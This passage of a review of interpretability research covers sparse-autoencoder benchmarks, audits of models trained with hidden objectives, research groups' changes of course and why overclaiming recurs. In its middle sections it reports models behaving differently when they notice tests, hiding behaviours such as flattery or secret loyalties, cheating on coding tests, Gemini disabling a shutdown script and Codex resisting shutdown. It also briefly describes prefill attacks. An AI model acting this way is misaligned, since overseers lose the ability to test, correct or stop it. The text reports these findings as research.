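On detection, most of the SAEs' deficit disappeared when the researchers chose the latent using labelled examples instead of published descriptions. The SAE was the same in both cases, so the deficit came largely from the descriptions. A method that only counts words also scored 0.914, which suggests that the texts were easy to tell apart.

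Better descriptions can't explain the steering result in the same way, since the latents that were best at detecting a concept were slightly worse at steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found a reason for this, which is that a latent that responds to a word doesn't necessarily make the model produce it. When they strongly amplified a latent that was active on "primary", the model wrote "school" over and over. Another latent wasn't noticeably active on words about hair, but amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

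Their *output score* measures this. They amplify a latent while the model reads a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", and check whether the words that the latent's direction favours become more likely. Keeping only latents with high output scores gave steering scores of 0.546 and 0.470 at two layers of the larger Gemma model, where *AxBench* had reported 0.191 and 0.140. LoRA had scored 0.602 and 0.580, and prompting about 1.07 at both layers.

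The improvement is real but smaller than it looks, because the scores in this set-up were already 0.293 and 0.387 without any filter. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose latent failed the filter, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all concepts.

The results in *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) have a similar limit. Jørgensen and Hansen matched latents to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". On several forums these latents steered about as well as LoRA, though not as well as prompting. But they kept only the 50 best matches for each forum, so the results show that some latents steer well, while a user who wants a particular concept may not find one that does.

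### Were these fair tests?

In all these contests, the researchers named the concept first and then tested how well each method detected or produced it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs add little to such tasks. An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks, and they usually contain less. For steering, developers have already trained language models to follow instructions, including easy ones such as "mention baseball."

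Despite the argument about information, SAEs could have outperformed simple baselines on limited training data by making the right pattern easier to find, as the DeepMind team hypothesized. The main dispute in the discussion under their post was whether a good SAE should have done so.

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, argued that SAEs should have done better if they really broke activations down into a complete set of crisp concepts. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disagreed. He thought that even a complete SAE whose latents were all understandable might not have produced better sparse probes. He saw the experiment as a test of whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts, which he did not consider a claim about SAEs. Nanda replied that he would have been content if SAEs had come a close second, but he took the large gap to mean that they had failed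 to find the right concepts. He also stressed that this was only one of several reasons the team gave SAE research lower priority.

Nanda's argument is stronger for the SAEs the team used, because probes trained on those SAEs' reconstructions showed that relevant information was missing. Marks's objection still matters for any general conclusion about SAEs, since nobody had a perfect one to test.

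Marks proposed a different use for SAEs, in cases where researchers know what they want to remove but have no data that isolates it. His example was a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies and has learned to rely on gender. With an SAE, a person can find and delete the latents about gender without any examples that break the correlation between gender and profession. Marks conceded that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Another commenter doubted that the problem would arise often in practice if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

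### Finding concepts nobody specified

Discovery reverses the task by starting with an outcome and searching for concepts that predict it. A publisher, for example, might have thousands of headlines and a record of how many readers clicked on each. An SAE trained on representations of the headlines supplies thousands of latents, each a candidate concept. The researcher selects the latents that best predict clicks, and a language model describes them. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Movva and colleagues used this method to find that mentions of surprise predicted more engagement with news and that mentions of food safety predicted lower restaurant ratings.

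Peng and colleagues report that these hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those from topic models, word counts or a prompted language model, and that human raters found them more helpful. Movva co-wrote both papers, so this isn't an independent assessment. The approach still has an advantage, because researchers can test the hypotheses without the SAE. For example, they can test whether surprise attracts readers by labeling the headlines for surprise. A latent that misses half the surprising headlines would make a poor detector, but it can still suggest a true hypothesis.

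*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also used SAEs to compare the behaviour of language models. The researchers ran other models' answers through one model with an SAE and looked for latents that were active more often on one model's answers. They found, for example, that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other models did. The SAE method found larger differences than prompted language models did, and the prompted models cost two to eight times as much.

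They also hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method found the combinations, but a prompted language model found them only when the texts were in certain orders.

Within months, a stronger baseline narrowed this lead. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe the differences between pairs of answers, then grouped the descriptions and summarized each group. On new prompts, the hypotheses from this method were about as accurate as those from an SAE and applied about as often. The SAE method tended to pick up small details. When a new version of Gemini used more tables, the SAE method reported more "pipe" and hyphen characters, while the language model reported more tables. Only the language model method detected that a fine-tuned model's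 answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68.

Neither method detected that another model had been trained to assume its user was female. The model never explicitly stated this assumption in its answers, and both methods used only a model's output. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's activations might have revealed the assumption.

### Audits of models with secrets

An audit with a planted secret can test that suggestion. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) studied a model trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. When the word was "smile", a sparse autoencoder latent for smiling was strongly active throughout the model's hints. But the *logit lens*, a much simpler tool, often revealed the secret word too. It applies the model's final step, which turns activations into scores for words, to the activations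 of an earlier layer, and requires no additional training. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) found that, in most settings, an auditor guessed secrets more often with information from either tool than with the model's text alone.

In a better-known game from 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and three of four teams of human auditors found it. SAEs were among the tools that initially looked impressive. Marks later acknowledged in the discussion of the DeepMind post that *semantic search*, which looks through the training data for passages with a similar meaning, was also a good way to find the objective.

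Four teams and one model are too few to establish which tool works best in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested more models in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each to hide one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, and had an AI agent investigate each model 16 times with each tool. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0 per cent with its best tool. In that tool, a helper model wrote varied openings, and the target model continued them as plain text, outside the chat format in which it had been trained to hide the behaviour. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model.

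Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did help in one case. With one version of a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the agent discovered the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 using an SAE, whose latents pointed it towards AI policy. Two of the methods that used only the model's text succeeded in 15 runs. In another case, the SAE showed the agent latents about the format of programming problems, a strong clue that the model was cheating on programming tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

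So the investigator agent caused some of the failures, and a more capable agent might make better use of the same latents. The SAE tool also took its activations from 50 generic prompts, which may not trigger a behaviour that appears only in special situations. Even so, the same agent did much better with some of the other tools.

### What a defeat shows

When a tool loses to a method that uses the same activations, the loss is evidence about the tool. The dense probe showed that the activations contained information about harmful intent, so the SAE, or the choice of a few latents, must have failed to isolate it. Even then, the loss is evidence only about the tool as it was used. In *AxBench*, using the tool differently raised its score from 0.695 to 0.917.

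When an SAE loses to a baseline that ignores the model's activations, the result is more informative about the task than about the SAE. Marks concludes from such results that the SAE's earlier success was less impressive than it had seemed, and that people need interpretability for fewer tasks. He puts a linear probe in the same category as these baselines if people use it only as a classifier and never examine its direction. By that standard, the DeepMind result is a warning for interpretability in general as well as for SAEs. A member of the DeepMind team replied that questions simple methods can answer today may become harder as models change, but agreed that researchers should always try strong baselines first.

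These contests bear less directly on the goal of understanding. Prompting makes a model talk about baseball without explaining how the model does it, and a probe can detect harmful intent without identifying the concepts involved. One commenter on the post imagined a model with its own concept, "schmarmful", which overlaps almost perfectly with what people call harmful. A latent that captured this concept exactly would lose to a probe trained on human labels, even though the latent described the model better. To reward such a latent, the commenter suggested a contest in which each method predicts the model's own behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request after reading only part of it.

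## Research groups that changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its research on SAEs in March 2025, after its SAE probes had performed worse than ordinary linear probes. That December it also gave up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. Such decisions are evidence about interpretability because they show what insiders came to believe, sometimes after failed projects they never published. But they also reflect funding, an employer's strategy and fashion, and outsiders can rarely tell how much each of these mattered. When a group bases its decision on a published experiment, counting both means counting the same evidence twice.

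It also matters whether a group abandons a technique, the goal of full reverse-engineering, or interpretability altogether. DeepMind's team reduced its work on a technique in March and abandoned that goal in December, but it still studies why models behave as they do and works with their activations.

### From sparse autoencoders to a "pragmatic vision"

In 2024, Google DeepMind's team mainly aimed to scale SAEs to larger models and do more basic research on them. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), a talk about the change of course, Nanda recalled learning little in the first half of 2024. The team had been improving how well SAEs reconstruct activations with a given number of active latents, without knowing what better reconstruction would make possible.

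The team learned more once it tested SAEs on tasks with measurable outcomes. Simpler methods did better on these tasks unless the aim was to find something unexpected. Smith and colleagues therefore announced that they would give basic SAE research lower priority "for the moment". The team later explained that it considered SAEs somewhat useful, but not enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

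By July 2025 Nanda's doubts went well beyond SAEs. Nanda told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he no longer expected interpretability to show reliably that a model isn't deceptive, because too much of the model would remain unexplained. Wiblin summarized the change in Nanda's view as a shift from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, an excerpt from the same conversation, Nanda warned listeners not to conclude that people should abandon the field or invest much less in it.

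The Google DeepMind team announced its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* on 1 December 2025. Some of its stated reasons were technical disappointments. SAEs still had large reconstruction errors that showed no sign of going away, and self-repair made the results of interventions hard to interpret. Networks designed to be interpretable weren't getting cheap enough to replace the leading models.

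Other reasons came from changes in AI. Language models now write long chains of reasoning, use tools and act over many steps, which makes their behaviour much harder to explain completely. They also show behaviour that researchers could previously only speculate about, such as recognizing when someone is testing them, so safety problems have become easier to study directly. The team also thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, might arrive within two to five years, so it gave extra weight to research that could produce useful results in that time.

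The team expected readers to ask whether it was just trying to prove its usefulness to Google. It denied this and said it had a lot of autonomy. Outsiders can't check that, but the team pointed out that people outside the AI companies, including Buck Shlegeris and Stephen Casper, had argued for a broadly similar approach. Their agreement counts against a purely corporate motive, but it doesn't rule out that the team was following a trend, since the team also thanked both of them for influencing its thinking.

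### What replaced reverse-engineering

The team now runs what it calls focused projects. Each starts from a *North Star*, a goal that would help AGI go well, and then uses a *proxy task*, something researchers can measure on today's models to track progress towards that goal. The team's main example is research by Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, or behaviour contrary to its developers' intentions, the rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at noticing tests and behaved well when it noticed one.

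Lindsey's group took the difference in activations between a prompt that suggested a test and one that suggested real use, then subtracted that difference from the model's activations as it ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than this subtraction. The long-term goal is to stop future models behaving differently when tested, and the proxy task is to suppress that behaviour in a current model.

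The team acknowledges another possible explanation for the 8 per cent. If the subtracted direction also carried concepts related to misalignment, removing it might have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The team doubts this happened, but gives it as an example of what researchers need to check.

In another project, the team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown came first, Gemini always complied. They did not need to look at the model's activations. A group called Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the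 clearer prompt, so confusion may not explain every case.

These examples also show how the team has widened its scope. It used to do only work that was both mechanistic (using a model's internals) and about interpretability (explaining the model's behaviour). It now does work that meets either criterion. The work on Sonnet changed the model by subtracting a direction from its activations, but didn't explain it in any depth. The shutdown study explained Gemini's behaviour without using its internals.

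The team advises researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes and reading a model's reasoning, and to develop complicated ones only when those fail. It still encourages exploratory projects, which start from curiosity instead of a proxy task, but it aims to pause after about two weeks and look for a proxy task that can validate the findings. It has kept SAEs as a tool for finding unexpected concepts, and it describes full reverse-engineering as one bet among several that others may reasonably pursue. It answered the question "Aren't You Just Giving Up?" with "Maybe?", and conceded that in a strict sense it was giving up on complete reverse-engineering, though it did not think it was giving up on making AGI go well.

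The team's later publications fit this description. Google DeepMind's *GDM Interp Progress Updates* lists five posts published within a week, about seven months after the announcement. Their subjects include models that behave worse when they notice a test, AI agents that look for differences between models, and the effect of fine-tuning on Gemini's safety. None of the titles mentions SAEs or circuits. These posts are better evidence of a change than the announcement alone because they show what the team worked on.

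### Objections to the new approach

In the comments under the announcement, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected that choosing projects for their expected impact steers people away from important discoveries. He argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially if they had considered only plans that might work within ten years.

Google DeepMind's team had partly anticipated this. It accepted that the most important insights might come from undirected research, and its members disagreed about how much of it there should be. But it argued that the field already had too much, because many researchers enjoy it most. The evidence for that claim is thin. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that pragmatic interpretability had 30 to 60 full-time equivalents, while Nanda had put the whole field at a couple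 of hundred people that July. Those figures suggest that pragmatic work was a minority, but the review's category is loose and includes people outside DeepMind's team, such as Lee Sharkey and Dario Amodei. The team found it hard to tell whether too many people were working on full reverse-engineering.

Ngo also worried that pragmatic projects would drift from making models safer to producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. Research on how models behave under test could serve either purpose. Rohin Shah, who had co-written the team's March post, replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental work. Ngo then clarified that the harshest part of the original comment, that most of the field seemed to have given up on solving the underlying problem, was mainly about other kinds of safety research. The two still disagreed about whether people can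 reliably reduce the risks from AI without a deeper scientific understanding of it.

Another commenter supported using measurable tasks but doubted that success on current models would carry over to future ones. In a *prefill attack*, a researcher forces a model to begin its answer with words such as "My secret is" and lets it continue. This works well now, but a more capable model might recognize the trick. The commenter proposed testing the attack on models that researchers had deliberately taught about it. Nanda agreed that such a model could test one specific prediction, but preferred ordinary models for open-ended exploration.

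This objection is harder for the team to dismiss than Ngo's because it accepts the team's own standard. A proxy task is useful only if doing well on it predicts success on the real goal, and nobody can check that for models that don't exist yet. The team concedes that proxies can mislead. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a test and still miss strategic deception. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) goes further, calling the approach "quietly broken" and criticizing it for keeping the tools of interpretability while judging success by a chosen metric.

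### An individual account

A researcher's move from one group or project to another is hard to interpret unless the researcher explains it. Bilal Chughtai, for example, co-wrote the survey of open problems with Sharkey and colleagues and, later in 2025, co-wrote the pragmatic vision. He may have changed his mind, changed jobs or done neither.

In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* (2024), Daniel Tan wrote that mechanistic interpretability had been disappointing on questions such as what a model's goals and beliefs are. Tan thought the indirect-object circuit from 2022 was still the most interesting one anybody had found in a language model, and said researchers couldn't agree on what a "feature" was. Tan had built tools for tracing circuits of SAE latents and had looked for the circuit behind refusals in a small Gemma model, largely without success.

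Tan compared the field to an attempt to cure diseases by understanding every gene in the human genome. This would be very powerful if it worked, but doctors can often find a good treatment sooner by testing what helps. Tan called the alternative "prosaic interpretability", which means studying models through observation and experiment without relying on an existing theory of how networks work. Tan then did a research placement with Owain Evans, who runs experiments on what language models can infer from their training data.

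Tan abandoned mechanistic interpretability as a main research area but kept trying to understand models. Tan also remained enthusiastic about training models to be interpretable and about automating interpretability research.

Fashion probably doesn't explain Tan's departure, since Tan described leaving just as other people were becoming more optimistic and start-ups were turning the methods into products. But Tan also listed personal reasons, including six months of limited progress, too little mentorship and, above all, a lack of enthusiasm for basic research on methods. The account is useful mainly because it separates these reasons from the scientific ones, which most organizations' announcements don't do. Tan also complained that a successful field would already have mapped many interesting circuits in models with 7 billion parameters. That complaint became less compelling in 2026, when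 Arora and colleagues found small circuits of neurons in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, although choosing between "has" and "have" is still far from the questions about goals and beliefs that interested Tan.

### Groups that stayed or expanded

Researchers at OpenAI considered much the same record and continued to pursue detailed explanations. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), published less than three weeks before DeepMind's announcement, describes models trained to work in simpler steps that people can trace more easily. Most weights in these *weight-sparse* models are zero, so each neuron has few connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* calls the project "a very ambitious bet" and acknowledges that mechanistic interpretability has so far been less immediately useful than other approaches. DeepMind's team had cited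 the high cost of such models as a reason to change course. OpenAI's researchers also expected the work to take a long time but considered it worth pursuing.

Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), published four days after DeepMind's announcement. Gao argued that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is really going on in a model, and that researchers were finding simpler and more faithful circuits. Gao knew the problems with SAEs, having been lead author of the 2024 study of SAEs on GPT-4. In the discussion of the essay, Gao said the opinion was personal and not necessarily shared by OpenAI's interpretability team, so the team's research is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than the essay is.

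Anthropic has also stayed committed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that finding out what models are thinking seems "a task of overriding importance", and in 2026 the company introduced natural language autoencoders. Some of its work already resembles what DeepMind's team recommends, as the Sonnet experiment shows, but Lindsey puts less emphasis on measurable tasks and uses them mainly to validate a finding at the end. In one project, the researchers spent a month or two exploring "What is the Assistant?" before they found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent its usual persona. They chose a concrete test only after that, which was whether strengthening the direction would make the model harder to jailbreak. DeepMind's team thinks such freedom suits a group with good judgement and early access to new models, but doubts that most researchers have these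 advantages.

The company Goodfire is the clearest case of expansion. Its *On optimism for interpretability* rejects the idea that AI has to be a black box, and its *Intentional design* proposes using interpretability to steer how models learn during training. Goodfire's immediate products can be more modest. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. DeepMind's team favours simple tools of this kind, so the two groups differ more about how much they can eventually explain than about which methods are useful now.

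The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (2026) reported that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders talked to Goodfire several times after a difficult summer, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (2026) reported that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Cammarata, who argues that neural networks are "already clean".

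Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that Goodfire declined to be bought by OpenAI because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways. Instead, on 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would assess its models from within the company. Goodfire's researchers will analyse model internals to monitor and debug training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

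The reported price of more than $5 billion shows that OpenAI's leaders thought interpretability could be very valuable, but not that Goodfire's methods give faithful explanations. A company that has just had security breaches may pay for any tool that might help explain them, and buying Goodfire would also have brought in a team of scarce specialists. Goodfire itself has a commercial interest in optimism about interpretability. Its research therefore needs the same tests as anyone else's.

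## Why overclaiming recurs

Researchers overrated saliency maps and sparse autoencoders for similar reasons, even though the two methods have little in common technically. The reasons concern how people judge explanations and which tests researchers run before they publish.

### Convincing pictures

People can feel they understand a model because a picture of it looks clear. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) call this the "seductive allure" of visualization. Saliency maps that mostly traced edges in the image had this appeal.

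In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use charts to study a model that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Five used SHAP. The other six used a *generalized additive model*, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so its charts show the model itself rather than an approximation. The researchers had deliberately replaced the ages of 10 per cent of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made predictions spike at that age. Only 4 of the 11 participants questioned the spike. One participant said of it, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems the researchers looked for, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

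In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine learning experience, about half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. They had less confidence in the model than the other participants but were about as willing to deploy it. Across both groups, roughly two thirds favoured deploying the model, and fewer than 6 per cent could accurately explain what the scores on any of the charts measured. People who had used machine learning for longer were somewhat better at reading the charts and less willing to deploy the model.

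Even a completely faithful explanation can make people worse at catching errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple linear model. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula put too much value on bathrooms ($350,000 each at New York prices), so it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, participants who saw the formula corrected this mistake less than those who didn't.

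The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model's. It returned in the fourth, except among participants who were warned that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula distracted people from the apartment. A short formula did help people predict the model's output, which is one of the expected benefits of transparency. The participants were laypeople, and the results might differ for experts or other kinds of model.

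In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells models for recognizing dog breeds. Participants saw photographs, the model's predictions and saliency maps, then rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives their median ratings.

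| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most participants noticed that the maps for the second model didn't highlight the part of the picture they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. Participants firmly rejected the third model, mainly because its predictions were wrong, which they could see without a map.

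A later experiment, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), included participants who did not know that a model might rely on an irrelevant signal. These participants did not conclusively reject models that relied on one, whichever explanation method they used. Among participants who knew of this possibility, only those using TCAV, which tests a model for a concept chosen in advance, rejected such a model.

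Explanations can help people find some faults, as LIME did when it showed students that a classifier was relying on snow. But these experiments give little reason to treat a user's confidence as evidence that an explanation works. They tested users, and the researchers who invent methods may be harder to mislead, though people had also judged Guided BackProp largely by appearance.

### Examples, proxies and narrow tests

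A researcher who presents a few striking examples usually assumes they are typical. Leavitt and Morcos borrow a case from Ferenc Huszár in which the image that most activates a neuron is very untypical. Suppose the neuron detects static, meaning images whose pixels vary randomly around mid-grey, and responds most strongly to the most probable such image. That image is a plain grey square, because mid-grey is the most probable value for every pixel, but real static almost never looks like that. If an image has 784 pixels, each with a standard deviation of 1, its typical distance from the grey square is √784 = 28. Feature visualization could therefore produce a grey square and lead the researcher to misname the neuron.

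Labels for BERT's neurons failed for a related reason. A neuron's top examples from one dataset shared a theme that its top examples from another did not. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite an earlier review that found that one in three explainability papers relied entirely on anecdotal evidence.

Numbers can also mislead if researchers treat a convenient measure as the goal. For example, the share of loss recovered made an SAE's reconstruction of GPT-4's activations look better than it was. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers often improve faithfulness scores without checking whether the improvement helps anyone do a task.

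A result from one dataset or a small model is another weak basis for a general claim. Influence functions, for instance, did well on a small network but much worse on deeper ones. Critics of interpretability can also generalize too far from narrow evidence. If Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had stopped after two experiments, they could have concluded that showing people a formula generally makes them worse at catching errors, and missed how much the effect depends on the procedure.

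### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts, a standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. With a 5 per cent significance threshold, testing 1,000 places where there is no real effect will produce about 50 false positives.

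Interpretability's equivalent of the dead salmon is a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* analyses 300 sentences from film reviews with a random version of BERT and finds activations that correlate with whether a review is positive. A standard correction for multiple tests would probably remove these correlations, but it would not remove a result that clearly beats chance and is still no better than one from a random network.

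To detect this second problem, researchers can compute the same score for the trained network and for B random ones, then calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

A small p means random networks rarely do as well. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Running this test with 100 random networks changed the interpretation of some familiar probing results. Probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but they did not do significantly better than probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on random networks only in the middle layers. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is available from the word embeddings and remains after random processing.

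Some researchers have cited the fact that probes can recover the latitude and longitude of places from language models' activations as evidence that the models represent space. But in Pythia-160m, the embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location, and about 38 per cent was still recoverable after random layers. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so training had added something, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

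The paper's broader proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state in advance which questions about the model the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure mistakes. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over questions q of D(model's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. Researchers would report this error and how much the explanation varies with the data and random seed. They would also test it against alternatives such as random weights, shuffled labels or a partly trained network. A researcher could still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, but readers would be able to see that choice.

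### Many explanations for one network

More than one explanation can pass all these tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this in several ways. For example, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" always give the same answer but use different steps.

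Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit in a network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. The neurons in each circuit were consistent with an average of about 536 different sets of logical steps, which gives 45,543 explanations in total. They also started with two algorithms, looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' steps under intervention, and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

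The totals probably exaggerate the number of distinct explanations, because two circuits count separately even if they differ by only one connection. But two different algorithms both have perfect matches, so a perfect match isn't enough to identify the algorithm.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Training a network on up to four logical functions at once reduced the number. Language models are much larger than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so we can't infer from these experiments how many explanations would fit one of them.

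More demanding interventions can sometimes rule out the wrong explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which neurons A and B both copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. The network still works after someone removes either A or B, so a circuit with only one of them looks complete. But if someone sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, while an explanation that includes only B predicts 0. Only the explanation with both neurons passes this test and the same test on B. In a large model, backup components can take over, as they did in the indirect-object circuit, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions would distinguish the candidate explanations.

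Someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues accept this as reasonable, provided that researchers state their goal.

### Old advice

Researchers have known about most of these problems for years. Zachary Lipton called for clearer definitions and aims in a paper that first appeared in 2016, and Doshi-Velez and Kim did the same in 2017. Leavitt and Morcos built on both in 2020 and described their recommendations as a collection of good practices rather than a discovery.

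They mainly recommended making claims that an experiment could prove wrong. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of network function" is too vague, because nobody can say what result would contradict it. "Feature-selective neurons exist" is testable but gives little information about what they do. A strong hypothesis would predict, for example, that removing curve-selective neurons lowers accuracy on round objects in proportion to the neurons' selectivity. It would also specify a rival hypothesis, that the network relies more on combinations of neurons, in which case removing such a combination should lower accuracy more.

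Lee and colleagues think causal and mechanistic research meets this standard more often than earlier work did. They add that using an explanation for debugging also requires a stable component to intervene on, predictable effects and clear criteria for failure.

In 2026 Moshkovitz and colleagues repeated the call for falsifiable claims and experiments with people. They put more emphasis than Leavitt and Morcos on stating who will use an explanation and for what, and they mainly criticise tools for users, not basic research on how networks work. Of the 617 papers they surveyed, 77 per cent proposed a new method and only 11 per cent formally defined what an explanation should achieve. These percentages are approximate because a language model classified the papers, and its answers matched the researchers' on 88 per cent of a sample of 25.

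Two studies give some direct evidence of why untested methods spread. In the same team's other survey, 52.9 per cent of the 34 researchers and practitioners chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 47.1 per cent because it was popular. Only 29.4 per cent cited rigorous research. Some participants in the study by Kaur and colleagues trusted a tool they didn't understand because it was public and widely used.

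The motives of people who publish new methods are less clear. Reviewers may prefer a new method to a careful test of an old one. That would fit the 77 per cent figure, but the figure doesn't measure what reviewers reward, and some critiques, such as the random-weights test for saliency maps, have been very influential. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that machine learning researchers avoid user studies because the studies are slow and expensive, though they call this anecdotal. Time and expense are less convincing reasons for omitting a random baseline, which often requires no retraining.

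A more plausible conjecture is that bad explanations survive because the field has no clear measure of progress. Elsewhere in machine learning, a bad method soon does worse on a benchmark, but even honest and careful researchers can miss a bad explanation. For example, four years passed between the introduction of Guided BackProp and the random-weights test. Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that the core problem is a mismatch between what researchers claim, test and deploy, rather than a lack of awareness. Lack of knowledge seems to matter too, since 44.1 per cent of their survey respondents said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

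### Room for unproven ideas

Applying strict standards too early could also do harm. Leavitt and Morcos call intuition "an indispensable first step" and point out that an interpretability method can be useful just by suggesting a hypothesis for other methods to test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its framework for the same reason.

The history of deep learning partly supports this view, because many methods proved useful before anyone had a theory of why they worked. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that those methods made measurably better predictions, whereas explanation methods have no equally clear sign of success. This difference is a good reason to test an idea before relying on it, but not to withhold it from publication until it has been tested.

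The same result can be a useful lead or an overclaim depending on how researchers word it. But labelling it exploratory doesn't always prevent misunderstanding, as Cammarata found with the essay on "already clean" networks.

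## Whether the record predicts failure or maturation

Repeated corrections could mean that interpretability researchers are attempting something impossible, or that they are getting better at finding their own mistakes. The dates of the corrections slightly favour the second view, but they can't show whether the methods will ever be good enough to make AI safe.

### The case for failure

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott call the field's returns "roughly nonexistent". Their examples include feature visualization, saliency maps, labels for BERT's neurons and SAEs. They also cite a 2023 DeepMind study in which researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla involved in one task. Those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

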